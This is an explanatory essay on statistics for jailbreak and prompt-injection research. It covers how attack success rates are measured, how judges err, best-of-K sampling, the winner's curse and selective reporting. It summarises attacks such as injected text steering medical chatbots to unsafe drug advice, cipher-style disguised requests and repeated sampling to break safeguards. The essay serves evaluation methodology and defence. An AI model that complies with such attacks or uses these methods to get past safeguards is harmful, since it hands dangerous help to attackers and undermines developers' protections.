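# Correcting Published Jailbreak and Red-Team Success Rates for Selective Disclosure

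## Attack reports and the results that go unreported

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, like one for help making a chemical weapon, and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a change of settings, that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker inserts text into material that the model reads for a user, for example through a compromised browser extension, and the model follows that text without the user noticing. A *red team* attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) traces how software has taken over much of this work from people, because manual testing is slow and expensive.

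Attack results reach the public by different routes. Academics write papers. Security firms test new models and publicise what they find. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 early in 2025 and counted all 50 as successes. Bounty hunters look for attacks because a developer pays for them, and the terms of payment often determine whether the result becomes public. Hobbyists trade prompts on social media, many under pseudonyms; *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* mentions Reddit users who wrote working jailbreaks by hand. Developers describe tests of their own models in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a release, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute publish some of their evaluations. Each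 of these is a *reporter*, a person or organisation that decides whether a result becomes public.

As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a red team often wants an existence proof, one example showing that a system can fail, rather than a success rate. Failed attempts don't serve that purpose, so there is little reason to record them. This becomes a problem when someone computes a success rate from the attempts that were recorded.

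### A study that counted its failures

That rate is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attacks, or of attack goals, judged successful. A goal is one harmful request, and the attacker may have had many tries at it. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most published ASRs are shares of goals, despite the name.

A medical experiment shows what a fully reported ASR looks like. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, wrote 12 clinical scenarios and tested whether injected text could make a chatbot recommend a dangerous or unsuitable treatment. In one of them the patient was pregnant and nauseous, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. The researchers ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, which makes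 108 attacked dialogues, and ran another 108 without the injection as controls. A success was an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn of a six-turn conversation. They counted 102 successes in 108 dialogues, or 94.4%. In the controls, the models gave such a recommendation unprompted in 4 of 108 dialogues, or 3.7%. (A breakdown by type of scenario in the same article lists only one, which would make it 0.9%.)

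The 108 is the *denominator*, the number the successes are divided by. It includes the six failures, and a reader can reconstruct it from the design.

Six failures in 108 could easily have been four or nine. The *standard error* puts a size on this kind of luck: it is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate that an endless run of the same experiment would give. For a proportion p from n independent trials it is

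√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.944 × 0.056 / 108 ) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a rough 95% interval, here from about 90 to 99%.

That calculation assumes 108 independent trials, but three runs of one scenario on one model are hardly independent. All six failures came from Claude 3 Haiku, in three of its twelve scenarios; it did not fail in any of the three thalidomide runs. Counting each scenario-model pair as one unit gives 36 units and raises the standard error to about 3.4 points.

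The standard error also covers only chance variation. If Lee and colleagues had required the unsafe advice to last until the sixth turn, they would have reported 75 successes in 108, or 69.4%, from the same dialogues. In the main text of the article, they also do not name the *judge*, the person or system that decided which answers were unsafe.

### Before comparing two rates

In May 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, published *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). It reported attack success rates of 98 to 100% against the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. One attack succeeded every time and two others 99.6% of the time. When the testers asked directly for the same sort of help, without an attack, the model refused every request.

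The published information does not support concluding from the 99.6% and 94.4% figures that DeepSeek's model is the weaker one. Struppek and colleagues do not report the number of prompts, the judge or the number of attempts per prompt. If 99.6% is a plain proportion, there were at least 223 trials, because with fewer, a single failure would lower the rate to 99.5% or less. The standard error would then be less than half a percentage point, so chance is probably not the main concern.

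The number of attempts per prompt matters more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that if attempts are independent and each succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues scored every dialogue separately. A test that kept the attacker's best result from several answers would report a higher success rate for an equally resistant model.

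The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues ran one attack on 50 requests against each of three models and scored the results in several ways. A judge that only looked for common refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150, or 96.0%. An AI judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 4, or 2.7%. When the researchers read the final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 of 50 had merely translated the request back into English. Those responses didn't look like refusals, but they were useless to an attacker. Struppek and colleagues say that the jailbroken model gave detailed and capable answers, so an error that large is unlikely in their case, but readers have only that description to go on.

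The reader also needs to know how the testers picked the attacks and settings they report. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) objects that many jailbreak papers publish results for only a few of the many available settings, and that readers can't judge from the best setting alone how typical its result is. FAR.AI's later test of another Chinese model also leads with a maximum. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report harmful help on "up to" 99.4% of requests, against 0.3% for direct requests. A maximum shows how badly a model can fail, but averages can be much lower. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, unsafe responses under attack ranged from 14.78% to 22.66% depending on the type of harm, with results combined over several systems and many attacks. For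 sexual content, the attacks lowered the rate from 20.31% to 17.67%.

Finally, different versions of a model can share a name. DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Pro in August 2026 and commissioned an outside test of it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) describes safety as much improved over the April version, though attacks that adapted to the model's answers still cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points. FAR.AI's figure from May cannot describe this version, and a drop in safety score is a different measure from an ASR. Even an unchanged model may produce a different ASR when retested, because, Srivastava and colleagues warn, an ASR applies only to the session that produced it.

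### Combining studies

Medicine has long had to combine many studies that differ in size and method into one answer. *Meta-analysis* is the statistical combination of results from two or more separate studies. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the handbook that guides the Cochrane reviews of medical evidence, describes it as a two-stage process.

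The analyst begins by expressing every result as the same quantity, the *effect size*. In a drug trial this might be the ratio of two death rates. For attacks it could be the ASR itself, or the ASR minus the rate in the controls, which for Lee and colleagues is 94.4 − 3.7 = 90.7 points. Some attack results can't be converted into a success rate. For example, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how many dollars an attacker would need to jailbreak them reliably.

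The analyst then takes a weighted average, usually weighting each study by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so that more precise studies count for more. For example, Lee and colleagues also ran the thalidomide scenario against three leading models of the day and succeeded in 14 of 15 dialogues, or 93.3%. The standard error is 6.4 points, compared with 2.2 for the main experiment, which gives weights of about 0.024 and 0.206. The larger experiment therefore counts more than eight times as much, and the pooled ASR is 94.3%.

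This weighting fails for success rates near 100%, where attack reports tend to cluster. Cisco's 50 successes in 50 attempts give a standard error of zero and therefore an infinite weight, although attacks with a true success rate of 94% would still succeed on all 50 prompts about one time in twenty. Deeks and colleagues discuss the same problem in trials where nobody in a group dies, and prefer other formulas for such data.

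A pooled figure can also average over results that really differ. *Heterogeneity* is variation between results beyond what luck would produce. In the medical experiment, the three models gave 100%, 100% and 83.3%, with all six failures on one model. If the models were equally vulnerable and the dialogues independent, this would happen about 3 times in 1,000. However, the failures fell in only three of the 36 pairings of scenario and model, so the dialogues may not have been independent. Three pairings would all belong to one model by luck about 9 times in 100, which makes this weaker evidence of a real difference. A common summary, I², gives the percentage of the variation due to heterogeneity rather than luck, but Deeks and colleagues caution that it is very uncertain when there are few studies.

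The meaning of the average depends on how the analyst treats these differences. A *fixed-effect* analysis normally assumes that every study measures the same quantity. A *random-effects* analysis assumes that the studies measure different but related quantities, and estimates the centre of their distribution. The second assumption seems far more reasonable for attacks on different models by different people, but a random-effects analysis also gives small studies relatively more weight. If small studies are made public mainly when their results are striking, Deeks and colleagues warn, this extra weight makes the resulting error worse.

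### The file drawer

Every pooling method works only with reported results. *Publication bias* is the distortion that arises when a result's *reporting probability*, the chance that it becomes public, depends on what the result is.

The classic illustration of selective reporting comes from psychology. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes an extreme case in which researchers test only effects that do not exist. At the usual threshold of statistical significance, 5% of their studies will find an effect by chance. If journals publish those 5% and the other 95% stay in file drawers, every published finding is false, even though nobody has cheated. Rosenthal named the problem, but he cites suspicions of it going back to 1959. He also added a way to calculate how many unpublished null results (studies that found no significant effect) there could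 be before a published conclusion no longer held.

The same pattern appears in practice, in a milder form. *Are Null Results Becoming an Endangered Species in Marketing?* (Hubbard and Armstrong, 1992) found that only 7.8% of 692 marketing papers with significance tests reported a null result. This is weak evidence of selective publication, since researchers may be good at choosing effects that exist. The paper also collects surveys from other fields, which are better evidence because they track results from study to publication. In one, counselling psychologists had submitted 82% of their studies with positive outcomes and 43% of the rest. Journals accepted 80% of the submissions with significant results and half of those without. Together, these rates imply that a positive study had about a 66% chance of being published and a null study about 22%.

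The same article cites a survey of clinical researchers that shows how such a filter affects a conclusion. Of 1,041 published trials, 55% favoured the new therapy, compared with 14% of the 271 trials that the same researchers had left unpublished. The combined share is about 47%. Even the combined data are incomplete, since only 156 of the 318 researchers answered.

Attackers can underreport refused requests just as researchers underreport null results. Suppose 20% of a large set of attempts succeed, and attackers report 66% of successes and 22% of failures, the same rates as the psychologists. For every 100 attempts, the public would see 20 × 0.66 = 13.2 successes and 80 × 0.22 = 17.6 failures, and would compute an ASR of 43%. Anyone who knew both reporting rates could work back to the original 20%.

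Nobody knows how many failed attempts go unreported for each published attack. An unpublished null result in psychology at least has a sample size and is kept on file, but a hobbyist who posts one working prompt may have tried a few others or hundreds, and may not remember how many. Attackers and developers also have opposite reasons for withholding results, so selective disclosure doesn't necessarily inflate the reported success rate. "The true attack success rate" can itself mean several things. Since Rosenthal, statisticians have developed many methods for estimating what is missing from journals, mostly for studies with known sizes and standard errors. Can those methods recover an accurate attack success rate from public reports?

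## What "the true attack success rate" can mean

Correcting a success rate requires first deciding what it should measure. Statisticians call this target the *estimand*, the exact quantity an estimate is meant to capture. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined drug trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. If the 65% survival rate was measured after two years and the 40% after three, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part. They argue that comparisons of attack success rates often have this fault.

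In their framework, an ASR estimates a probability, and three choices determine which one. The *goal distribution* specifies which harmful requests count and how often each comes up. The *success criterion* defines which responses to them are failures of the model's safeguards. The *attack conditions* cover what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. Researchers must also decide how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single verdict.

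The choice of requests alone can make an ASR meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests that another team had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly harmless. A model that answers harmless requests gets a high ASR without doing anything wrong. Comparing ASRs between kinds of harm has a similar weakness, because nobody has checked that the requests about crime are as hard to get past a model as the requests about hate speech.

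Public jailbreak reports have no defined goal distribution, because each attacker picks the goals, perhaps for their importance or perhaps because they seem easy. An analyst who pools such reports has to impose a list of goals from outside, or the average will depend on the attackers' choices as much as on the model.

### One attempt or many

The simplest target is the *one-shot rate*, the chance that a single attempt at a goal succeeds. The *best-of-K rate* is the chance that at least one of K attempts does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

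1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this gives 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

The number 392 comes from a 2023 comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for a rival, both against Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method drew 392 responses for each goal, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program passed the most promising one to the judge. The rival method got one response per goal. If all goals were equally vulnerable and all attempts independent, a method with a one-shot success rate of 0.56% would reach 0.89 in 392 attempts. The new method may still have been better, but readers can't tell from these two figures.

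Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well an attacker could do by repetition alone. They sent the 160 requests, unaltered, 50 times each to the smaller Llama 2 7B, using a setting that makes the output unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The team that wrote the requests, using a different judge, had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. These results are old, since Llama 2 dates from 2023, and some of the 83% must come from requests that were never harmful.

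Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 50 requests that were mostly much worse, at an ordinary randomness setting. When Llama 2 7B answered each request once (K = 1), none of their three judges found a success. When it answered each request 100 times (K = 100), one of those judges, an AI, gave an ASR of 50%, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. In another of their tests, changing the number and arrangement of attempts turned one attack's 32-point lead over another into a 50-point deficit.

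The formula holds for a single goal but not for an average over goals with different success rates. Suppose attempts against one model succeed 1% of the time on every goal, while attempts against another succeed 2% of the time on half the goals and never on the rest. Both models have a one-shot attack success rate of 1%. After 392 attempts per goal, the attacker will have succeeded on about 98% of the goals with the first model and 50% with the second.

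*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this inequality by letting the success probability vary between goals according to a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large K, the share of goals still unbroken then shrinks in proportion to K^(−α). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which the paper uses in a simulation, the one-shot rate is 9.1% and the best-of-100 rate is about 74%. Ten times as many attempts would still leave about 40% of the goals unbroken after 100 attempts unbroken. If all goals were equally vulnerable, the same one-shot rate would give a best-of-100 rate of 99.99%.

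Rankings can change with K for the same reason. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that the attack with the lower one-shot rate had overtaken the other by the fifteenth attempt. They also predicted the best-of-1000 rate from 100 attempts per goal with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But the calculation requires success and failure counts for every goal, including goals where nothing worked, which attackers who publish only their successes don't provide.

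ASR sometimes means something even stricter. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if all K attempts succeed, which has probability p^K. With p = 0.9 and K = 10, an attack scores 35% by this rule and almost 100% by the best-of-K rule.

A record filtered by outcome is a biased sample for estimating the one-shot rate. If attackers are three times as likely to report a success as a failure, as in the earlier example with the psychologists' reporting rates, the odds of success in the public record are three times the true odds. If they report only successes, the public rate is 100% whatever the true rate is. A single verified success shows little more than that p is above zero.

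The best-of-K rate is less sensitive to missing failures, because once someone has achieved a goal, further failures at it don't change the result. Suppose an analyst fixes a list of 50 goals in advance and finds verified public successes for 30. Then attackers collectively achieved at least 60% of the goals, no matter how many failures went unreported. But the analyst doesn't know K. The 30 successes may have taken 300 attempts or 300,000, and a popular model will attract more attempts than an obscure one, so the analyst can't use the 60% to compare models. The list also has to come from the analyst. If it includes only the goals that attackers reported achieving, it leaves out the goals nobody could achieve, and the rate is again 100%.

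### The strongest attack

Many attacks have adjustable settings, so one set of tests can produce several success rates. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* distinguishes three. The *mean* is the average ASR over all the settings tested, the *best* is the ASR of the most successful setting, and *union coverage* is the share of goals for which at least one setting succeeded. For one attack on Mistral-7B, a small open model, 36 settings gave a mean of 15.9%, a best of 81% and a union coverage of 100%. For another attack on the same model, the figures were 39.7%, 69% and 88%. Across two attacks and three models, union coverage was 18 to 33 percentage points above the best setting's ASR.

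The mean is the one-shot rate of an attacker who picks a setting at random. Union coverage is a best-of-K rate in which every attempt uses a different setting. The best setting's rate comes closest to another target, the success rate of the strongest known attack.

Security researchers often care most about this last rate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, one who adapts to it and has no artificial limit on computing power. They retested 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks chosen and tuned for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks the defenders had tried, but they were far too low as estimates of what a determined attacker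 could do.

Selective reporting does less damage here, since publishing only the best of twenty methods gives the same maximum as publishing all twenty. But the public maximum will be too low if people keep their strongest attacks private, to go on using them or because a developer paid them not to publish.

The highest measured rate among many settings can also be too high, because it is partly luck. If 36 settings all had a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tested each independently on 100 goals, the best would score about 61% on average. Retesting the best setting on new goals removes this error. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the best attack's rate on the goals used to select it as a different estimand from its rate on new goals.

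Measuring the strongest attack's success rate requires counting successes over a fixed list of goals, so one successful jailbreak does not establish it. Testing any single attack on the whole list and counting every result gives a lower bound on that rate, subject to chance and errors by the judge.

### The cost of breaking a model

The strongest attack may succeed nearly 100% of the time against most models, yet take far more effort against some than others. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards with leading AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that, as of December 2025, AISI's testers had found a *universal jailbreak*, one attack that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system they had tested. But with two models released six months apart, an expert took 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one and more than 7 hours from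 the other.

The time or money needed to break a model is therefore a separate quantity to estimate. If attempts are independent and each takes an amount c of time or money, the first success takes c/p on average, where p is the one-shot success rate. With p = 0.01, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. Real attackers learn from their failures and from each other, so the one-shot rate is no longer enough to calculate the total. AISI's 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the 7-hour attack required a new jailbreak. Once someone publishes a new jailbreak, the next attacker may also need only minutes, at least until the developer fixes the weakness.

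Tests that measure cost have to count failures as they go. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) does this, and estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports only a minimum cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the tests found no universal jailbreak for either. The figures assume an attacker who has the researchers' tools.

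*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes an ASR in which a success counts for less the more steps it took. This score is convenient for ranking attacks, but a low score could mean either that an attack usually fails or that it usually works but takes many steps.

A record that omits failed searches also omits the money spent on them, so it makes models look cheaper to break than they are. Suppose ten attackers spend $100 each and only one succeeds and posts the result. The public sees a $100 jailbreak, but the attackers spent $1,000 in total. If the $100 figure is accurate, it proves that someone could break the model for that price, which may be all a developer needs to know, but it doesn't show what the next attacker should expect to pay.

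### Errors by the judge

All these targets refer to real successes, whereas an ASR counts the responses that a judge labelled as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the two for one-shot tests. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it labels as successes, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. The expected ASR is then

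E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge labels 80% of the responses from each correctly. Yet one system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them: the numbers imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, against 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. An analyst who knew these rates could solve the equation for a,

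a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

and would get 0.5 for both.

This correction fails when the judge can barely tell successes from failures, because TPR − FPR is then close to zero and small errors in either rate produce large errors in a. This may be common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on responses to attacks on four open models, and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Their accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model, so error rates measured on one combination may not hold for another.

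Nguyen and colleagues' results also support this. One attack scored 96.0% with a judge that looks for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with an AI judge. On a different attack, the classifier counted no successes and the AI judge counted 37.3%, so no single conversion factor between these judges could be right for both attacks. The judges may also define success differently, in which case some of their disagreement isn't error.

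Grading mistakes can also lower the ASR. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels for biological requests, the judge missed 21 of 61 real successes and counted none of the 19 failures as successes.

With many attempts per goal, however, even rare false positives add up. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses and its mistakes are independent, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that it will count a goal as broken within 50 attempts about 39.5% of the time, even if the model never complies. The figure is 30% over 36 attempts, so some of the union coverage reported for 36 settings may come from the judge. Over 392 attempts it is 98%, the same rate a perfect judge would report for a model that complies 1% of the time, so the ASR alone can't distinguish the two cases. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied on generating many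 responses had the highest ASR before correction for false positives and the lowest after it.

### When one success is enough

Some questions can be answered without a rate. One verified success is enough to show that someone can get a model to help with a particular harmful request, no matter how many failures went unreported. Red teams often want this kind of existence proof. A lack of public successes doesn't prove that the request is beyond reach, since it may mean that the model is robust, that few people tried, or that those who succeeded kept quiet.

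Verification matters most here because the conclusion rests on one response. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* covered only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed in 1,437 of 6,642 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints this share as 78%, but it also says that the lowest harm scores were the most common.) At that rate, one flagged response is poor evidence of a jailbreak. If the judge's mistakes were independent, ten flagged responses to the same request would include at least one real success about 91% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since judges make far more mistakes on some requests than on others. Having a person read the response, and ideally a second team reproduce it, provides much better evidence.

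An existence proof also doesn't help much in comparing models when, as AISI found, every system has a jailbreak. Comparisons need a rate or a cost, and unreported failures affect both. Medicine's methods for dealing with unpublished studies mostly estimate an average effect, so they best fit the one-shot rate, or a best-of-K rate if every report uses the same K. The success rate of the strongest attack and the lowest cost of a jailbreak are extremes, so a method that recovers the average perfectly could still get both wrong.

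## Luck, real differences and the choice to report

Suppose a team tries twenty variants of an attack and publishes only the one with the highest success rate. That variant may have scored highest through luck in the sampled responses, it may be the strongest of the twenty, or the team may have measured it under favourable conditions, such as a lenient judge or a model with a particular weakness to it. All three can produce the same published number, but the standard corrections for selective reporting mainly remove the effect of luck.

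### The best of twenty

To see how much luck can do alone, suppose all twenty variants have a true success rate of 60% and the team tests each on 100 prompts. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant should score about

60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%.

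Anyone who tests the same variant again on new prompts should expect 60%. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. It also invalidates standard confidence intervals for a candidate picked because it scored highest, as Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*.

Larger tests leave less room for luck. On AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the best of the twenty variants should score about 64%. With only five prompts, there is an 80% chance that at least one variant succeeds on all five. Luck is therefore a serious problem for an informal report based on a handful of prompts, but a modest one for most benchmark papers. Adding variants raises the best score slowly. Even the best of 1,000 equally good variants, tested on 100 prompts each, would score only about 76%.

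Now suppose the variants really differ, with true rates that average 60% and have a standard deviation of 15 points. The strongest one has a true rate about 28 points above the average, or 88%. The top scorer won't always be the strongest variant, but it will usually be nearly as strong. The team would publish about 89% and a replication would yield about 87%, so almost all of the top scorer's lead over the average is real.

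If τ is the standard deviation of the true rates and s is the standard error of each measurement, the share of a variant's lead over the average that is real is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + s²).

This is zero when the variants are all equal, and 225 / (225 + 24) ≈ 0.90 in the example with real differences. *Shrinkage* methods correct a winner's score by multiplying its lead by an estimate of this share. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments that compare many treatments, describes such corrections as partial. They also need an estimate of τ, normally from the losing variants' results. If the team publishes only the winner's 69%, a reader can't tell whether to shrink it to 60% or leave it almost unchanged. A reader who knows that there were twenty variants can at least put an upper limit on the average effect of luck, which is largest when all the variants are equal and adds 1.87 standard errors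 in that case.

The size of the winner's curse can also mean two different things. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the gap between the top score and the best variant's true rate from the gap between the top score and the winning variant's own true rate. In the example, the first gap is about 1 point and the second is about 2 points, and a replication measures the second. The paper also points out that someone who only wants to choose the best option cares about the true outcomes, not the estimates. A red team that needs a strong attack can therefore reasonably pick the top scorer without correcting its score, but the correction matters if the team publishes that score as a measurement.

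Scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, reflect both luck and real differences between models. The scores come from users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much this could raise a score, the researchers, several of whom worked for Meta's competitor Cohere, submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

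The 17-point gap can only be luck, since the copies were identical. If the published margins are 95% intervals, the 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so some of it is probably real. A company benefits from publishing the higher score whether the gap is luck or real, but repeating the test would tend to remove only the part due to luck.

### Favourable settings and judges

A larger test doesn't correct for favourable conditions. If a judge accepts useless answers as successes, adding prompts only gives a more precise estimate of an inflated rate. The judges that Nguyen and colleagues compared disagreed by far more than luck could explain in a test of ordinary size.

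The choice of settings can also greatly change an attack's success rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* reports results for an attack on Mistral-7B with 36 settings. The best setting had a success rate of 81%, while the mean across settings was 15.9%. Luck could explain, on average, at most about 11 points of that 65-point gap, so most of it comes from real differences between the settings.

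The full grid of results shows where the 81% comes from. The attack is supposed to disguise a request in a code, but one setting controls how many letters stay unchanged, and at its highest value all of them do. The six combinations with that value averaged 66%, and one of them scored the 81%. The 30 combinations that did encode the request averaged 6%, and the best of them reached 28%. Another team that reran the best setting would probably get close to 81% again, so a correction for luck would not reveal that the figure badly overstates the success rate of encoded requests.

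For each attack in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the researchers tried a range of documented settings on about 15 development prompts against three models and kept the settings with the highest success rates. They then ran the benchmark on different prompts. This prevents luck in the selection from inflating the results, but the results still describe each attack at or near its best. Qwen2.5-7B was both one of the three development models and one of the eight models in the benchmark, so the researchers warn that its measured vulnerability may be too high.

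Choosing settings that favoured the attacks raised the overall share of unsafe responses only from 11.08% to 18.65%. For some attacks, the researchers could not reproduce the published success rates. They suggest that this is because papers define success differently, newer models may resist older attacks, and an attack tuned to one model often works less well on others. These reasons don't involve luck, and measuring how much luck contributes requires rerunning the attacks under the same conditions.

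### Thirty attacks rebuilt

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks using a system of three AI agents. One agent reads a jailbreak paper and writes a plan, another turns the plan into code, and a third checks the code against the plan. The system had the help of the original code for 22 attacks and worked from the text alone for the other eight. The researchers then tested each attack under its own paper's conditions, with the same dataset, model and definition of success, and the same judge where feasible.

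On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the original papers had reported. The differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, with an average absolute difference of 5.7 points. The split was about even by either of the paper's two counts: its text has 16 attacks above the published rate and 14 below, while its results table has 14 above, 14 below and two equal.

If every published rate had been the best of twenty equally good variants, each tested on 100 prompts with a true rate between 60% and 80%, the rebuilt attacks should have fallen short by about 7 to 9 points on average. No shortfall of that size appeared. The individual differences aren't surprising, because two independent runs of the same attack with a true rate of 80% differ by an average of 4.5 points through chance alone when each uses 100 prompts, and by 6.4 points when each uses 50.

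When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below its paper's result, Fang and colleagues had another AI agent look for reasons and revise the code. They kept the revised version if it scored at least as well as the old one. Attacks that scored above their papers' results, even by 20 points, got no such review, so this procedure could raise the average but not lower it.

The revisions affected six attacks. According to the text, their average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points, and five of the six improved. A gain of 8.6 points on six of the 30 attacks raises the overall average by 1.72 points, so the overall average before the revisions was about 0.26 − 1.72 ≈ −1.5. The table gives the six attacks a final average of −5.7 instead of −7.6, which would put the overall average before the revisions at about −1.8.

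The average of 30 differences that vary this much has a standard error of between 1 and 2 points. So even without the revisions, the shortfall would be small and possibly due to chance. It is clearly less than the 7 to 9 points that best-of-twenty reporting would produce with 100 prompts. The 3 or 4 points that such reporting would produce with 520 prompts are harder to rule out.

The revisions may also have been justified, because small details of the code matter a lot. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks twice. The papers had reported an average success rate of 77.0%. The rebuilds averaged 66.5% when based on the papers' text alone and 86.3% when Fang and colleagues could also consult the original code. The attack with the largest gain over its paper seems to have benefited from more reliable retries, so it is as much an improved version as a replication. The average near zero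 therefore combines rebuilding errors that lowered some rates with improvements that raised others. These effects could cancel out, and could also hide a few percentage points of luck in the original papers.

Rerunning attacks on the papers' datasets leaves another kind of luck undetected. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes chance variation in a model's answers to a given question from variation due to which questions are in the test. A rerun on the same prompts shows only the variation in answers. If an attack always works on 70 of 100 prompts and never on the other 30, every rerun will give 70%, even if the attack would succeed on only 60% of harmful requests in general. This difference needs no correction if the estimand is the success rate on AdvBench itself, but estimating the rate for a wider range of requests would require testing the attack on new prompts.

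The 30 attacks are also not a random sample of the literature. Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, another public set of harmful requests. When a paper gave several results, they used the one in its main table for the most recent GPT model. In a conference talk, they mention a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 alone, so 30 attacks are a small part of the field. They are probably also among the easier ones to check. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed 72 papers on the security of language models and found that 53 didn't identify their models precisely enough for reliable reproduction. Published rates may hold up less well in papers that give less detail.

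### The same attacks on other models

Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on AdvBench against ten models, always with GPT-4o as the judge. The attacks still did well against the older models, with average success rates of 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.5% on GPT-4o. The average was 29.5% on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

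These same attacks had earlier matched their papers' results closely. The published rates were mostly accurate for the models and conditions the authors chose, but many are poor guides to other models. This need not involve dishonesty, since authors can't test models that don't exist yet. But a reader who uses a published rate to estimate how vulnerable a newer model is could be wrong by 50 points or more, and correcting for luck would remove at most a few points of that error.

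The results also show large real differences between attacks. On GPT-5.1, six of the 30 attacks scored 0% and the strongest scored 94%. On GPT-OSS-120B, half scored 0% and one reached 82%. The attack that scored 94% on GPT-5.1 scored 0% on GPT-OSS-120B and 100% on Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba. The 15-point standard deviation in the earlier example looks low by comparison. In tests with 50 or more prompts, an attack that scores far above the others on a given model is most likely stronger against that model.

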